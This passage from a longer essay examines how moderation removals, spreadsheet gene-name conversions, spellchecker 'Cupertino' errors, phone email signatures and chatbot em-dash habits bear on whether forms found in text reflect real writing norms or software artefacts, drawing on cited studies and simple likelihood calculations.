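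Authors also delete their own comments, out of regret, for privacy or because a moderator asked them to. Reddit marks these cases "[deleted]", but Stack Overflow often provides no such information. Cheriyan and colleagues followed up 19,872 comments in which a program had found suspect words. Moderators had deleted 28 per cent and authors 9 per cent, while 18 per cent were still on the site. The other 45 per cent had disappeared for unknown reasons. Cheriyan and colleagues think the authors probably had second thoughts, which would make many of these deletions a kind of self-criticism, but could not confirm this.

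### What a removal notice restores

In r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, report that its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. The words "Comment removed by moderator" replace the text, and the moderator usually adds a public reply that gives the reason and explains how to appeal. Each removal counts as a formal warning, and a third within six months leads to a temporary ban.

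Unlike a bare "[removed]", such a notice shows that a person objected, names the moderator and identifies the rule, which readers can look up on a page of moderation standards. Because the notices are signed, readers can also count how many moderators enforce a given rule. A newspaper correction gives both the wrong version and the right one, but these notices leave out the offending words, so someone who reads that a comment broke the rule against hostility doesn't learn how hostile it was. To learn where the limit lies, they would need an archived copy of the comment. Park and colleagues used such copies to build NormVio.

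The notices also made it possible to test whether the sanction works. People who break a rule may behave better afterwards simply because they have calmed down. But a comment often stays up for hours before a moderator removes it, and some users post again in the meantime. Srinivasan and colleagues used the behaviour of these users to help separate the effect of the removal from the effect of calming down. Removal did reduce rule-breaking in the period immediately after it, which fits the inequality of Leibo and colleagues, but Srinivasan and colleagues found no evidence that it made people's language less toxic.

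Public explanations are numerous but cover only a small share of removals. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) found 11.8 million explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, in 61,261 communities. That is about 1.2 million per half-year, compared with the 81 million removals in the second half of 2025. If earlier periods were similar, only one or two removals in a hundred had an explanation of this kind. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted only messages that addressed the user by name.

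As with newspaper corrections, a low rate of explanation need not matter in a large corpus. But the explanations come mainly from communities that choose to give them, and many are copied from a template. Zhou and colleagues classify notices by whether they were posted by a bot, from a moderator's personal account or from an account shared by a whole team. A notice from a shared account gives the reason but doesn't show which moderator made the decision, so several such notices could reflect the judgment of one moderator or of many.

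The source of a removal notice may also affect who keeps posting. Zhou and colleagues found that users were most likely to cut back their posting sharply after a notice from a shared account, and least likely after one from a bot. Bots and people may handle different kinds of offences and users, so the type of account may not cause the difference. If removals do drive people away, the community loses their later comments as well as the removed one, and those who remain will appear to agree with the rules more than the original membership did.

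## Gene names turned into dates, and other errors blamed on software

Software can also change people's words before anyone reads them, as when it replaced "cooperation" with "Cupertino", the name of the Californian city where Apple has its headquarters. In the published record of a 1998 European Central Bank press conference, somebody asks "where the limits of this Cupertino would be". A NATO publication reported in 2003 that "the Cupertino with our Italian comrades" had been very fruitful. Revealing Errors, a blog about technology and its mistakes, quotes both.

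Zimmer, in *When Spellcheckers Attack*, traces the error to some older spellcheckers that had "co-operation" in their word lists but not "cooperation". When a user typed the word without a hyphen, the program marked it as an error and offered similar words from the list, with "Cupertino" at the top. Users in a hurry accepted the suggestion. Zimmer reports dozens of Cupertinos in online documents from the United Nations, the European Union, NATO and other bodies.

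Michael Quinion's *Cupertino*, on World Wide Words, describes the same result in Word 97 set to British English, where "co-operation" was only second in the list. He writes that Word made the change automatically, whereas Zimmer and Revealing Errors describe a suggestion that the user accepted. Programs and settings varied, so both may have happened.

The European Commission's English translators called the error the "Cupertino effect". The earliest example in Word Spy's *Cupertino effect* is from the September 2000 issue of their magazine, *Language Matters*. Elizabeth Muller wrote there that most of her colleagues now knew of the effect and had added "cooperation" to their spellcheckers' custom dictionaries. This is good evidence that they regarded the word as correct, because they took some trouble to stop the program from flagging it.

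### How a gene becomes a date

Biologists refer to genes by short symbols. Until recently, SEPT1 was the symbol for the human gene septin 1, and MARCH1 stood for a gene whose full name begins "membrane-associated ring finger". Genetics papers often come with supplementary files that list thousands of such symbols, and many of these files are Microsoft Excel spreadsheets.

When a researcher opens a text file of gene symbols in Excel, or pastes or types the symbols into a sheet, Excel converts anything that looks like a date into one unless the researcher has already formatted the cells as plain text. SEPT1, for example, becomes 1 September. The cell displays "1-Sep", but Excel stores a number that counts the days from the beginning of 1900. For 1 September 2016, that number is 42614, and the cell shows it if somebody later changes the format to "number" or "text". Once the researcher saves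 the file, it no longer contains the letters SEPT1.

Excel also turns some identifiers into numbers. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, give the example of 2310009E13, which Excel treats as scientific notation and displays as 2.31E+13.

The computer's language setting also affects which gene names become dates. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found AGO2 converted to 2 August, probably on a computer set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. MEI1 had become 1 May, apparently because "mei" is Dutch for May, and TAMM41 had become "Jan-41", apparently because "tammikuu" is Finnish for January. In one file the protein "jun-1" had become 31 May, and the researchers suspect that the program had subtracted one day from the beginning of June.

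### How many papers contain the error

Ziemann and colleagues screened 35,175 Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their program treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and similar conversions. They opened every suspect file to check it. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 per cent) contained errors, with 23,861 converted gene names in total. Of the 987 affected files, 166 had no other information, such as an accession number, that could identify the gene a date had replaced.

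In the larger 2021 screen, Abeysooriya and colleagues searched 166,139 genomics articles published between 2014 and 2020 and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel. Of these, 3,436 (30.9 per cent) contained errors. That rate is about half as high again as in the earlier screen, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the new screen covered far more journals and also searched for five-digit numbers such as 42614, which the earlier one had not. Such numbers accounted for 15.7 per cent of the affected files that the researchers examined by type of error. If the same share applies to papers, leaving out these numbers would lower the rate to about 26 per cent. More than half of the difference between the screens would then have another cause, most likely the wider choice of journals.

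The yearly figures are a better guide to the trend because the method was the same throughout. The share of affected papers was 30.1 per cent in 2014 and 31.4 per cent in 2020, and it stayed between 28 and 33 per cent in all seven years.

A small later sample gave a similar result. Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022), in *Gene Updater*, checked files that 11 journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 (34.6 per cent) of the 81 that contained gene symbols. With so few files, the underlying rate could easily have been anywhere from 25 to 45 per cent. Eighteen of the 28 files came from a single journal, *Nature Communications*.

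### Why complaints changed so little

A paper in *BMC Bioinformatics* first described the conversion in 2004. In the screen published in 2016, 13.8 per cent of that journal's papers with Excel gene lists contained the error. The screen attracted a good deal of attention on technology sites and social media. Abeysooriya and colleagues expected the error rate to fall afterwards, but it did not.

Criticism can change behaviour that people are aware of. For example, rule-breakers on r/changemyview behaved better for a while after a moderator removed a comment. But nobody decides to write "1-Sep" for a gene. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the gene lists often ran to tens of thousands of entries and that users did not realise Excel was changing any of them. Excel gave no warning when it converted a symbol, and as of 2021 users could not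 switch the conversion off. They could prevent it by formatting the cells first, but only if they already knew about the problem.

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Ziemann and colleagues found several files with errors in the first few rows, where anyone who opened the file would probably have seen them. Sorting the column brings the dates to the top, so checking takes a minute, but each person in the process could leave it to someone else. Abeysooriya and colleagues divide the blame among software developers, reviewers, journal editors and the researchers themselves, especially senior ones. Some scientists have argued that the errors hardly affect a paper's conclusions. Koh and colleagues disagree, because programs that look up what a set of genes does can't match a date to a gene, so the gene drops out of the analysis.

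An error rate that stays the same through years of criticism is some evidence that people aren't producing the pattern on purpose. This is weak evidence by itself, since newspapers also keep making mistakes that everyone condemns.

The error was most common in some of the most respected journals. In the 2021 screen, it appeared in 39 of 74 papers with gene lists in *Cell* and 52 of 118 in *Nature*, compared with about a quarter in *BMC Bioinformatics*. Abeysooriya and colleagues think this is probably because papers in prestigious journals come with more and longer lists, though they did not test this. Someone who tried to learn how to write gene names by imitating the best journals would therefore have been more likely to encounter dates.

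### Changing the names instead

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves names for human genes, eventually replaced 27 gene symbols that Excel had been turning into dates, after agreeing on new ones with the researchers who worked on those genes. The table shows some examples from Koh and colleagues.

| Old symbol | Date in Excel | New symbol |
|---|---|---|
| SEPT2 | Sep-02 | SEPTIN2 |
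| MARCH1 | Mar-01 | MARCHF1 |
| MARC1 | Mar-01 | MTARC1 |
| DEC1 | Dec-01 | DELEC1 |

MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, but both became 1 March. A reader who finds that date in an old file can't tell which gene it was without further information, such as a description in the next column.

The new symbols are norms in the full sense because a committee has stated them, specialists have agreed to them, and databases treat them as official. Agreement matters because the committee can't establish a symbol just by approving it. From 2001 to 2009 the official symbol for one gene was FRAP1, but nearly everyone called it mTOR. The committee and its counterpart for mouse genes contacted 115 researchers, and after long discussions most of them settled on MTOR.

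Scientists chose the symbol MARCHF1 deliberately, but only because of a fault in a spreadsheet. Programmers often adopt software to enforce a standard they already hold, but here scientists changed a standard to suit software that nobody had adopted for that purpose. A reader who saw only the old and new symbols couldn't tell this from the added "F", and might suppose that biologists had learned something new about the gene, which is a common reason for renaming one. The committee changed IGJ to JCHAIN, for instance, because the old symbol wrongly suggested that the gene encoded an immunoglobulin.

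Frequency is a poor guide to which of the three forms is now correct. According to Koh and colleagues, most published gene expression data still had the old symbols in 2022. A count across such files would find SEPT2 more often than SEPTIN2, and would also find "2-Sep". To interpret the count, a reader would have to know already that SEPT2 is a former norm, SEPTIN2 is the present one and "2-Sep" is an artefact. The date of a file helps only with SEPT2 and SEPTIN2.

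The renaming also left many gene names unchanged. Abeysooriya and colleagues imported the gene names of several hundred species into Excel and found 1,544 that it converted to dates, from 104 species or other groups. As of 2021, genes in zebrafish, fruit flies and thale cress, among other organisms, still needed new symbols.

Software makers have responded too, though not always for the better. In Ziemann and colleagues' tests, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice converted gene symbols and Google Sheets did not, but by 2021 this had reversed. In 2023 Microsoft added an option to Excel that turns off the conversion to dates. The June 2022 sample is too early to show whether that option has helped, and probably too early to show the full effect of the new names. Neither change repairs files already published.

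### What blame for a tool shows

A person who writes "the spellchecker did it" disowns the form that appeared, so the remark is evidence against that form being a norm. It is also evidence for the form that the tool replaced, but it may not identify that form exactly. Jokes about "Cupertino" show that people expected a word for working together, but not whether it should have a hyphen. Both "cooperation" and "co-operation" are acceptable, and Quinion calls the hyphenated form standard in British English. Muller's remedy is more specific, since she and her colleagues added "cooperation" to their dictionary.

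Such evidence can also go out of date. The complaints about Excel in 2004 and 2016 implied that SEPT1 was the gene's correct symbol, which it was at the time. A language model that learned the symbol from those complaints would now give people one that the committee has withdrawn.

### Apologies for typing on a phone

Some people blame their device for mistakes before they have made any. Morgan (2012), in *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication*, gives the example of phone users who add the line "Please excuse any brevity or typos" to the end of their emails. The writer accepts that typing errors are faults, or expects the reader to, and blames the device for them. This is evidence of a norm against typing errors even when the message contains none. But once the owner has set up the line, the phone adds it to every email, so a thousand copies from one person provide little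 more evidence than one.

"Sent from my iPhone" is harder to interpret. Apple supplied it as the default, so its presence may mean only that the owner never changed it. In *Why you should always include 'sent from my iPhone'*, published by Writing Skills, Rob Ashton recounts how the line reappeared on his phone after a software update. He meant to replace it, but two weeks later he still hadn't, and was wondering whether it might win him some leeway for the odd typo. The line had begun as an artefact of the software and was becoming an excuse, but his correspondents would have seen the same words throughout.

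In 2012, Caleb Carr and Chad Stefaniak tested whether the excuse works. They showed 111 students an email from a fictitious human resources director at a large accounting firm. The email came with or without errors, and with or without "Sent from my iPhone" at the end. Ashton counted at least a dozen mistakes in the faulty text, including missing apostrophes and full stops. The errors lowered the students' opinion of the sender's credibility and competence and of the firm's prestige, but the signature significantly reduced this effect. According to Associations Now's *Lunchtime Links* (2013), students found the faulty message from the phone nearly as credible as the correct one from a computer.

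Morgan's master's thesis from the same year found no such allowance. He asked 239 American adults to read an email exchange between two colleagues who had never met, and varied the second man's reply. The reply was 7 or 37 words long, had no misspellings or a few (one in the short version, five in the long one), and ended with or without "Sent from my iPhone". Misspellings made the man seem less intelligent and less conscientious, and the signature did not significantly reduce either effect. Readers had noticed the signature, though, because those who saw it rated the message as slightly harder to type, with an average ease score of 3.16 out of 5 instead of 3.38.

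Morgan suggests that people may regard typos as preventable even on a phone. In an earlier experiment he cites, readers did excuse errors when they learned that the sender came from another culture. With his sample size, Morgan would very probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but he could have missed a small one. Carr and Stefaniak had only about 28 students for each version. The two studies also measured different things, since a reader might trust a message from a busy director and still think its author careless.

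In both experiments, typing errors harmed the writer's reputation, which is evidence from outside the text of a norm against them. The results differ on whether readers relax this norm for messages written on phones. If readers do, a typo in an email from a phone is a lesser fault than the same typo in a letter, and a model that corrected both would be stricter than the people it learned from.

### False excuses and the wrong culprit

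If blaming a phone makes readers more forgiving, people have a reason to do it even when the phone isn't at fault. Anyone can type "Sent from my iPhone". JOE's *The reason you should always include sent from my iPhone* points out that a woman in the television series *Baby Reindeer* ends all her emails with it, though she doesn't own an iPhone. People may also invent errors to amuse others. Readers of Language Log's *Cupertinos in the spotlight* (2013) suspected that many of the text messages on the humour site Damn You, Autocorrect! were made up, but the site's creator had already answered that charge elsewhere.

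More often, the tool was involved but did less than people suppose. In 2009 the Republican committee of Washington, DC, issued a press release about Vivek Kundra, an Obama administration official, and called him "Vive Kendra", using Word's first suggestions for his two names. In a comment on Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* (2009), Thierry Fontenelle of Microsoft explained that Word would underline the name but not replace it, so somebody must have chosen the suggestions. Zimmer called people's readiness to do this "the great mystery of the Cupertino effect". Whether Word or a careless user was at fault matters little to the question of norms, because in neither case was anyone upholding "Vive Kendra" as a standard.

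Whether software is to blame for a form matters more when some people uphold that form. In a comment on Zimmer's article, a sub-editor at a British magazine complained about American spellings in copy by British writers. The sub-editor thought the writers believed "organise" was wrong because their spellcheckers used an American dictionary. Another reader replied that Britons who write "organize" are more likely to be confident spellers who override a British spellchecker, or people who have looked the word up in the *Oxford English Dictionary* or Fowler. Neither offered evidence about the writers in question, and both explanations may be right for different people. But anyone who relied on the first comment alone would conclude that "-ize" in British prose comes from software, and would then correct writers who were deliberately following a dictionary. Writers who use dashes on purpose face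 a similar suspicion now that readers blame dashes on chatbots.

People are sometimes right that a machine caused an error but wrong about which machine. In 2013 a television station's captions identified a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing by an actress's name. One reader of Language Log called this a Cupertino effect caused by a name missing from a database. A second assumed that the station used speech recognition. A third explained that stenographers usually type live captions in a kind of shorthand, which a computer turns into English. Similarly, a comment blaming Google Sheets for a date in a gene list would probably have been wrong in 2016 but could have been right in 2021.

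People also made such errors before software did. One commenter on "Vive Kendra" remembered a typist who regularly changed "timelines" to "timeliness". Another had heard of a thesis about a manic depressive in which the typist changed "manic" to "maniac".

One can often test an accusation against software by trying to reproduce the error. In 2006 a newspaper reported that police had "denitrified" some youths and seized their paintball guns. Zimmer (2006), in *The mysteries of paintballing*, guessed that the reporter had typed "dentified" for "identified", and found that Word suggested "denitrified" as a correction. According to Revealing Errors, it was Word 97's only suggestion. The spellchecker is by far the best explanation, since hardly anyone would type this chemical term by accident, though the reporter never admitted to using one.

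The test is less useful when a slip of the finger could easily produce the same result. Language Log's *Cupertino of the week* (2009) discusses a newspaper report that called an old log cabin "incest-infested" instead of "insect-infested". Mark Liberman showed that Word 2007 suggested "incest" first for the misspelling "incect". When a reader objected that the journalist might have swapped two letters, Liberman agreed that he had no real basis for choosing between the explanations.

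### Before anyone noticed

People can blame a tool for a pattern only after they notice it. The press conference with the odd "Cupertino" took place almost two years before Muller's article. Without an explanation, the word could pass for an idiom. Lexilogia's *Lexicographical nanny* quotes someone who had lived in Cupertino and came across the phrase "lack of Cupertino". This reader correctly worked out from the context that it meant a lack of cooperation, and asked how the city's name had acquired that meaning. The inference was sensible, but the reader wrongly assumed that people had adopted the expression on purpose, until hearing about the spellchecker.

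The chance that anyone has noticed an artefact affects what a search for blame can prove. Let d be that chance, t the chance that a search finds a comment blaming a tool for an artefact that somebody has noticed, and f the chance that it finds one wrongly blaming a tool for a norm. With the probability for a norm on top, as before, the likelihood ratios are:

LR(blame present) = f / (d × t)

LR(blame absent) = (1 − f) / (1 − d × t)

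Suppose, with invented figures, that t is 0.6, f is 0.02 and the probability of a norm starts at 50 per cent. If people notice every artefact, finding blame has a ratio of about 0.03 and lowers the probability to 3 per cent, while finding none has a ratio of 2.45 and raises it to 71 per cent. If people notice only one artefact in ten, finding none has a ratio of 1.04 and barely changes the probability. Finding blame then has a ratio of 0.33 and lowers the probability only to 25 per cent, because false accusations make up a larger share of all accusations.

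The gene lists contained better clues than comments. A careful reader could have suspected a fault before 2004 just from seeing a date in a column of gene names. Five-digit numbers are harder to recognise as dates, but they also have a pattern. When Abeysooriya and colleagues converted the numbers in 340 files back into dates, 292, or 86 per cent, fell in March or September. Those two months make up 17 per cent of the year, so the numbers were very unlikely to be arbitrary codes. Files produced with programming languages such as R or Python don't contain the conversion, so comparing tools would also have suggested that the spreadsheet was at fault.

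Even a deliberate search for an artefact can miss some cases, as the 2016 screen did by leaving out five-digit numbers. Many artefacts also look normal. In October 2005 the *New York Times* reviewed the first episode of a programme in which the comedian Stephen Colbert had introduced the word "truthiness". The review had "trustiness", which was Word's first suggestion, and a reader who hadn't seen the programme had no reason to doubt it. A commenter on Language Log recalls Brazilian books in which the common verb "ter" was capitalised mid-sentence, apparently because Word took it for an abbreviation of the Portuguese for Tuesday. He couldn't remember any titles, but if he is right, a foreign learner might have tried to work out the rule behind the capital.

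The blog Revealing Errors observes that a perfectly spelled document doesn't remind anyone that spellcheckers exist. Software is therefore probably responsible for much of the uniform spelling in recent text, although there is also a norm behind it. A commenter there recalls that in 2001 Yahoo silently replaced "eval", a command in the programming language JavaScript, with "review" in people's writing. Where "eval" stood alone, the result was an ordinary English word, but people noticed the filter because it also turned "medieval" into "medireview".

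## The em dash and the blame put on chatbots

"Medireview" was strong evidence of software because nobody would choose to write it. The em dash (—) is much weaker evidence, because people used it long before they had computers. It sets off part of a sentence more strongly than a comma. The *Chicago Manual of Style* omits the spaces around it, the Associated Press includes them, and British publishers usually prefer a shorter dash with spaces, according to Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*. Yet by 2025 many readers treated the mark as a sign of machine writing. *Is This a ChatGPT Hyphen — or Just Good Writing?* (Lee, 2025) describes the stigma and the nickname "ChatGPT hyphen".

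A reader who writes "ChatGPT did this, look at the dashes" is claiming that chatbots have made the em dash more common and that a chatbot produced this particular text. Good evidence now supports the first claim, but it gives only limited support to the second.

### How often language models use it

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models from five companies for thousand-word essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.09, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 3.53. Two of Meta's Llama models produced none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. The highest human rate exceeded that of every model in the study, including the 14.03 that GPT-4.1 reached in longer essays.

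Eight essays are a small sample, and published essayists probably use more em dashes than most people. The comparison still shows that some chatbots don't overuse them and that some people use them heavily.

Freeburg also told four of the models to avoid markdown, which uses symbols in plain text to mark headings, lists and bold type. A further instruction prohibited em dashes as well. The table gives the number of dashes per 1,000 words, rounded to one decimal place.

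| Model | No restriction | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

Chatbots also differ in how they space em dashes. In a small informal test, Keleher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes, while GPT-4.1 put none around 52 of its 58. A reader who treated spaced em dashes as the mark of a chatbot would miss most of GPT-4.1's.

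OpenAI has responded to the complaints. Brewster (2026), in the newsletter *The Medium is the Message*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to avoid em dashes when users ask it to. Freeburg cites an earlier post by Altman, but says in one place that Altman admitted an adjustment to suit users and in another that he admitted a deliberate increase, so it is unclear what OpenAI had done before. GPT-5.4 used far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1 even without being asked.

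### Proposed explanations

Freeburg thinks the habit comes from markdown, which is common in the web text that models learn from. Markdown uses hyphens and rows of hyphens to mark boundaries, so a model might learn to put a dash between units of text. An instruction to avoid markdown would then remove the headings and lists but leave the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Freeburg compared a Llama model before and after the stage of training in which developers adjust its style. The earlier version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, a rate so far below that of the human essays that markdown is hardly needed to explain it. The later version produced none. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is difficult to test, because later training could have either amplified or suppressed the effect of markdown, so both high and low rates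 fit the theory.

There are several compatible explanations for chatbots' use of em dashes. The blogger Sean Goedecke, whom Freeburg cites, points to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when writers used the mark most. The people who rate chatbots' answers during training may also prefer prose with dashes because it sounds educated. McGill University gives a simpler explanation, that models pick up any structure that is common in their training text unless somebody corrects it later. To separate these explanations, someone would need to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text, and Freeburg knows of no suitable collection without markdown.

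All the companies' models learn from similar web text, so the differences between them suggest that later training matters a lot. But the models also differ in many other ways, so even this is an inference.

### The rise in published writing

Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, counted em dashes in 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. Czuma registered the analysis plan before computing the results, so he could not pick whichever measure gave the largest effect. The main measure was whether a paper's Discussion section contained at least one em dash. The share of papers that did rose from 4.23 per cent before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 11.58 per cent afterwards.

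The share stayed near 4 per cent through 2023, then reached 8.0 per cent in 2024 and 20.3 per cent in 2025. This fits the gradual adoption of a tool better than a sudden change at ChatGPT's release.

The result held up under two checks. Splitting the earlier papers at June 2021 showed a difference of only 0.13 percentage points, which suggests that dashes were not already coming into fashion. Dashes also did not multiply in the acknowledgements and the statements about data, as they should have if medRxiv's software had been inserting them. The papers came from 53,430 different first authors, so a few enthusiasts can't have caused the increase.

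Czuma first looked in PubMed, the largest online collection of medical publications, and found no em dashes. PubMed standardises punctuation and preserves the original typographic forms in only about 0.6 per cent of abstracts. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that medical authors never use the mark.

Other kinds of writing show a similar rise. Brewster counted about one em dash per 1,000 words in leading essays on the newsletter platform Substack from before ChatGPT, and nearly five in those from the first months of 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes also became more common in press releases from members of the United States Congress.

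### Counting excess words

Dashes show that published prose has changed, but not how many authors had help from language models. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues developed a way to estimate this by finding words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier trends would predict. The 379 words they found include "delves" and ordinary words such as "these" and "potential". They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024.

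That figure was a minimum, and Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why it was too low. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word and h the share expected without chatbots, which they project from the trend in 2018–2022. If β is the share of papers written with some help from a model, and m is the share of those papers that contain the word, then:

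q = (1 − β)h + βm

Since m can't exceed 1, it follows that:

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, against an expected 33 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, but the formula gives a minimum share of assisted papers of 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 per cent, because some of those papers would have contained "these" anyway. A set of many words gives a higher minimum, since an assisted paper is very likely to contain at least one of them. Holzwarth and colleagues chose the set with the highest reliable minimum and used that minimum as an estimate of β. In simulated data, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true value.

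They applied the method to nearly 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. By December 2025, 89 per cent showed signs of assistance somewhere in the text, and 68 per cent showed them in the abstract. To compare sections fairly, they took passages of equal length and found signs of assistance in 68 per cent of those from Discussions and 32 per cent of those from Methods.

The 89 per cent includes papers in which a chatbot only polished a few sentences. It also depends on the assumption that the old trends in human vocabulary would have continued without chatbots. The estimate is too high if people have learned these words from reading chatbots' prose, and too low if they have started avoiding them. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than the effect of direct editing. Their results broadly agree with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which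 over 70 per cent of respondents used models for help with writing.

### What a dash reveals about one author

The two medical studies allow a rough estimate of how much a single em dash proves. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share of Discussion sections with signs of assistance at 68 per cent for 2025. Suppose the same was true on medRxiv, and that authors without help still used em dashes in 4.23 per cent of Discussions. The share of assisted Discussions with a dash would then be:

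(0.203 − 0.32 × 0.0423) / 0.68 ≈ 0.279

A dash is about 6.6 times as likely in an assisted Discussion as in an unassisted one (a likelihood ratio of 0.279 / 0.0423). Finding a dash would raise the probability of assistance from 68 to 93 per cent, but finding none would lower it only to 62 per cent, because most assisted Discussions have no dash.

An accusation based on an em dash is more likely to be false where fewer authors use chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 28 per cent of papers from the United Kingdom had chatbot assistance in 2025, compared with 85 per cent from South Korea. For a British paper, a dash raises the probability of assistance from 28 to about 72 per cent, so more than one accusation in four would be false. British authors may also have used more dashes before chatbots, which would make the error rate higher. The accusation makes no sense for papers posted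 before ChatGPT's release, and 1,368 of those on medRxiv had an em dash in the Discussion.

The em dash is even weaker evidence of chatbot use in published essays, since all eight in Freeburg's sample contained it. Readers would have to compare the number of dashes, and the writer who used the most was human.

People who blame a chatbot for an em dash may be right that the writer had help but wrong about who wrote the paper. Someone who wrote every argument and asked a chatbot to correct the English could end up with the same dash as someone who asked it to write the whole Discussion. By contrast, people who blamed a spreadsheet for the dates in gene lists were nearly always right.

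### Wikipedia's signs of AI writing

Volunteers who look for undisclosed machine text on Wikipedia keep a long list of clues on its Signs of AI writing page. The clues include inflated claims about a subject's importance ("a pivotal moment"), phrases such as "serves as" where "is" would do, excessive boldface, markdown symbols that don't work on Wikipedia, and remarks meant for the chatbot's user, such as "I hope this helps". Some of these are much stronger evidence than others, because a person might well write "pivotal" but is unlikely to add "I hope this helps" to an encyclopedia article.

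Wikipedia's editors describe their list of signs of AI writing as observations, not rules, and the page is neither a policy nor a guideline. They ask people not to treat the signs as the problem, because removing them could make machine text harder to detect while leaving false claims or invented sources in place. Someone looking for statements of rules could easily mistake the list for a style guide that prohibits everything on it. Some Wikipedians may have done so, since FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces wording from October 2025 that includes the reassurance "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

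The editors also warn readers not to trust their own judgement too far, and cite research on how often people are wrong. In a 2025 study of German theses, people recognised 57 per cent of the machine texts but also attributed 36 per cent of the human ones to a machine. In another study from that year, experts recognised 90 per cent of machine texts and misjudged only 3.3 per cent of human ones. If one text in ten came from a machine, about 75 per cent of the experts' accusations would be correct, but only 15 per cent of those by readers like the ones in the German study.

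False accusations can drive away new editors. They have also become more serious since March 2026, when English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. An editor who points to a dash may now be accusing someone of breaking a rule, although using dashes is allowed.

In June 2026, Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" page still listed the em dash as a current sign, useful only in combination with others. By October, the editors had moved it to a section on historical signs, dated "2022–September 2026". They cite a July study in which Claude was the only current model to use more em dashes than professional writers, while ChatGPT used fewer. They also say, without a source, that many of the newest models no longer use em dashes at all.

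### Writers who avoid the mark

Some authors seem to avoid words that readers associate with chatbots. "Delve" became noticeably rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints after people publicised it as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta, who studied the decline, think authors changed how they selected and edited the chatbot's output.

The evidence for the em dash is weaker. Its share in medRxiv Discussions fell from 23.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 20.9 per cent in the first four months of 2026. That may be the start of a decline, but the cause could be newer models using fewer dashes or authors deleting them, and the figures can't distinguish the two. Brewster found no such fall on Substack.

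A writer who removes a dash because she expects readers to think her lazy or dishonest for using it is acting on what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. If enough readers make the accusation and enough writers anticipate it, avoiding the em dash becomes a norm, with suspicion as the sanction. The norm also applies to people who have never used a chatbot. Obeying it may not protect them from suspicion, because Wikipedia's editors now suggest that prose with little punctuation besides commas and full stops is a sign of machine writing, though this claim also lacks a source.

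Such a norm would be hard to detect by counting dashes, because the same complaints would lead both chatbot developers and writers to make the dash rarer. Better evidence would be drafts from which people had removed their own dashes, or editors' instructions to remove them, with reasons.

### Correction, expectation and codification

A form that began as a by-product of software can become a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, propose three markers of this change. The first is correction, where editors, teachers or checking programs treat departures from the form as errors. The second is expectation, where people expect others to use the form and think others expect it of them, so leaving it out calls for an explanation. The third is codification, where the form enters templates, style guides or marking schemes.

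Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that a form can become a norm even if people don't know or believe that a machine produced it. In their example, teachers at a school adopt a chatbot's phrases for giving feedback. The phrases spread from class to class and eventually enter the marking criteria. Students who write differently may then lose marks, even if nobody remembers where the phrases came from.

Liapis and Panagopoulos's proposal is conceptual, and they use the school as an illustration without claiming that it has happened anywhere. The three markers fit well with older accounts of norms, and all leave traces that a researcher could look for. But Liapis and Panagopoulos don't make clear whether one marker is enough. Codification alone would be weak evidence, because people may ignore a style guide. Correction by a program is also doubtful evidence unless somebody endorses the result. Old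 spellcheckers treated "cooperation" as an error and suggested "Cupertino", but that didn't make "Cupertino" a norm.

By these markers, heavy use of the em dash has not become a norm. Czuma's figures show that the mark has spread, but there is no sign that editors insert it into prose that lacks it or that readers demand an explanation when it is missing. People instead report pressure to avoid it. Liapis and Panagopoulos allow for this, noting that avoiding a form known to be typical of machine text can become a sign of competence.

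Beliefs about origin matter much more to a norm of avoidance than to the school's phrases, because readers object to the dash only because they think it comes from a chatbot. That belief may not stay true. If the newest models have stopped using em dashes, a dash in a new text will soon be evidence that a person wrote it, and editors who still remove it will be correcting people for something the models no longer do.

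## Code review comments about style

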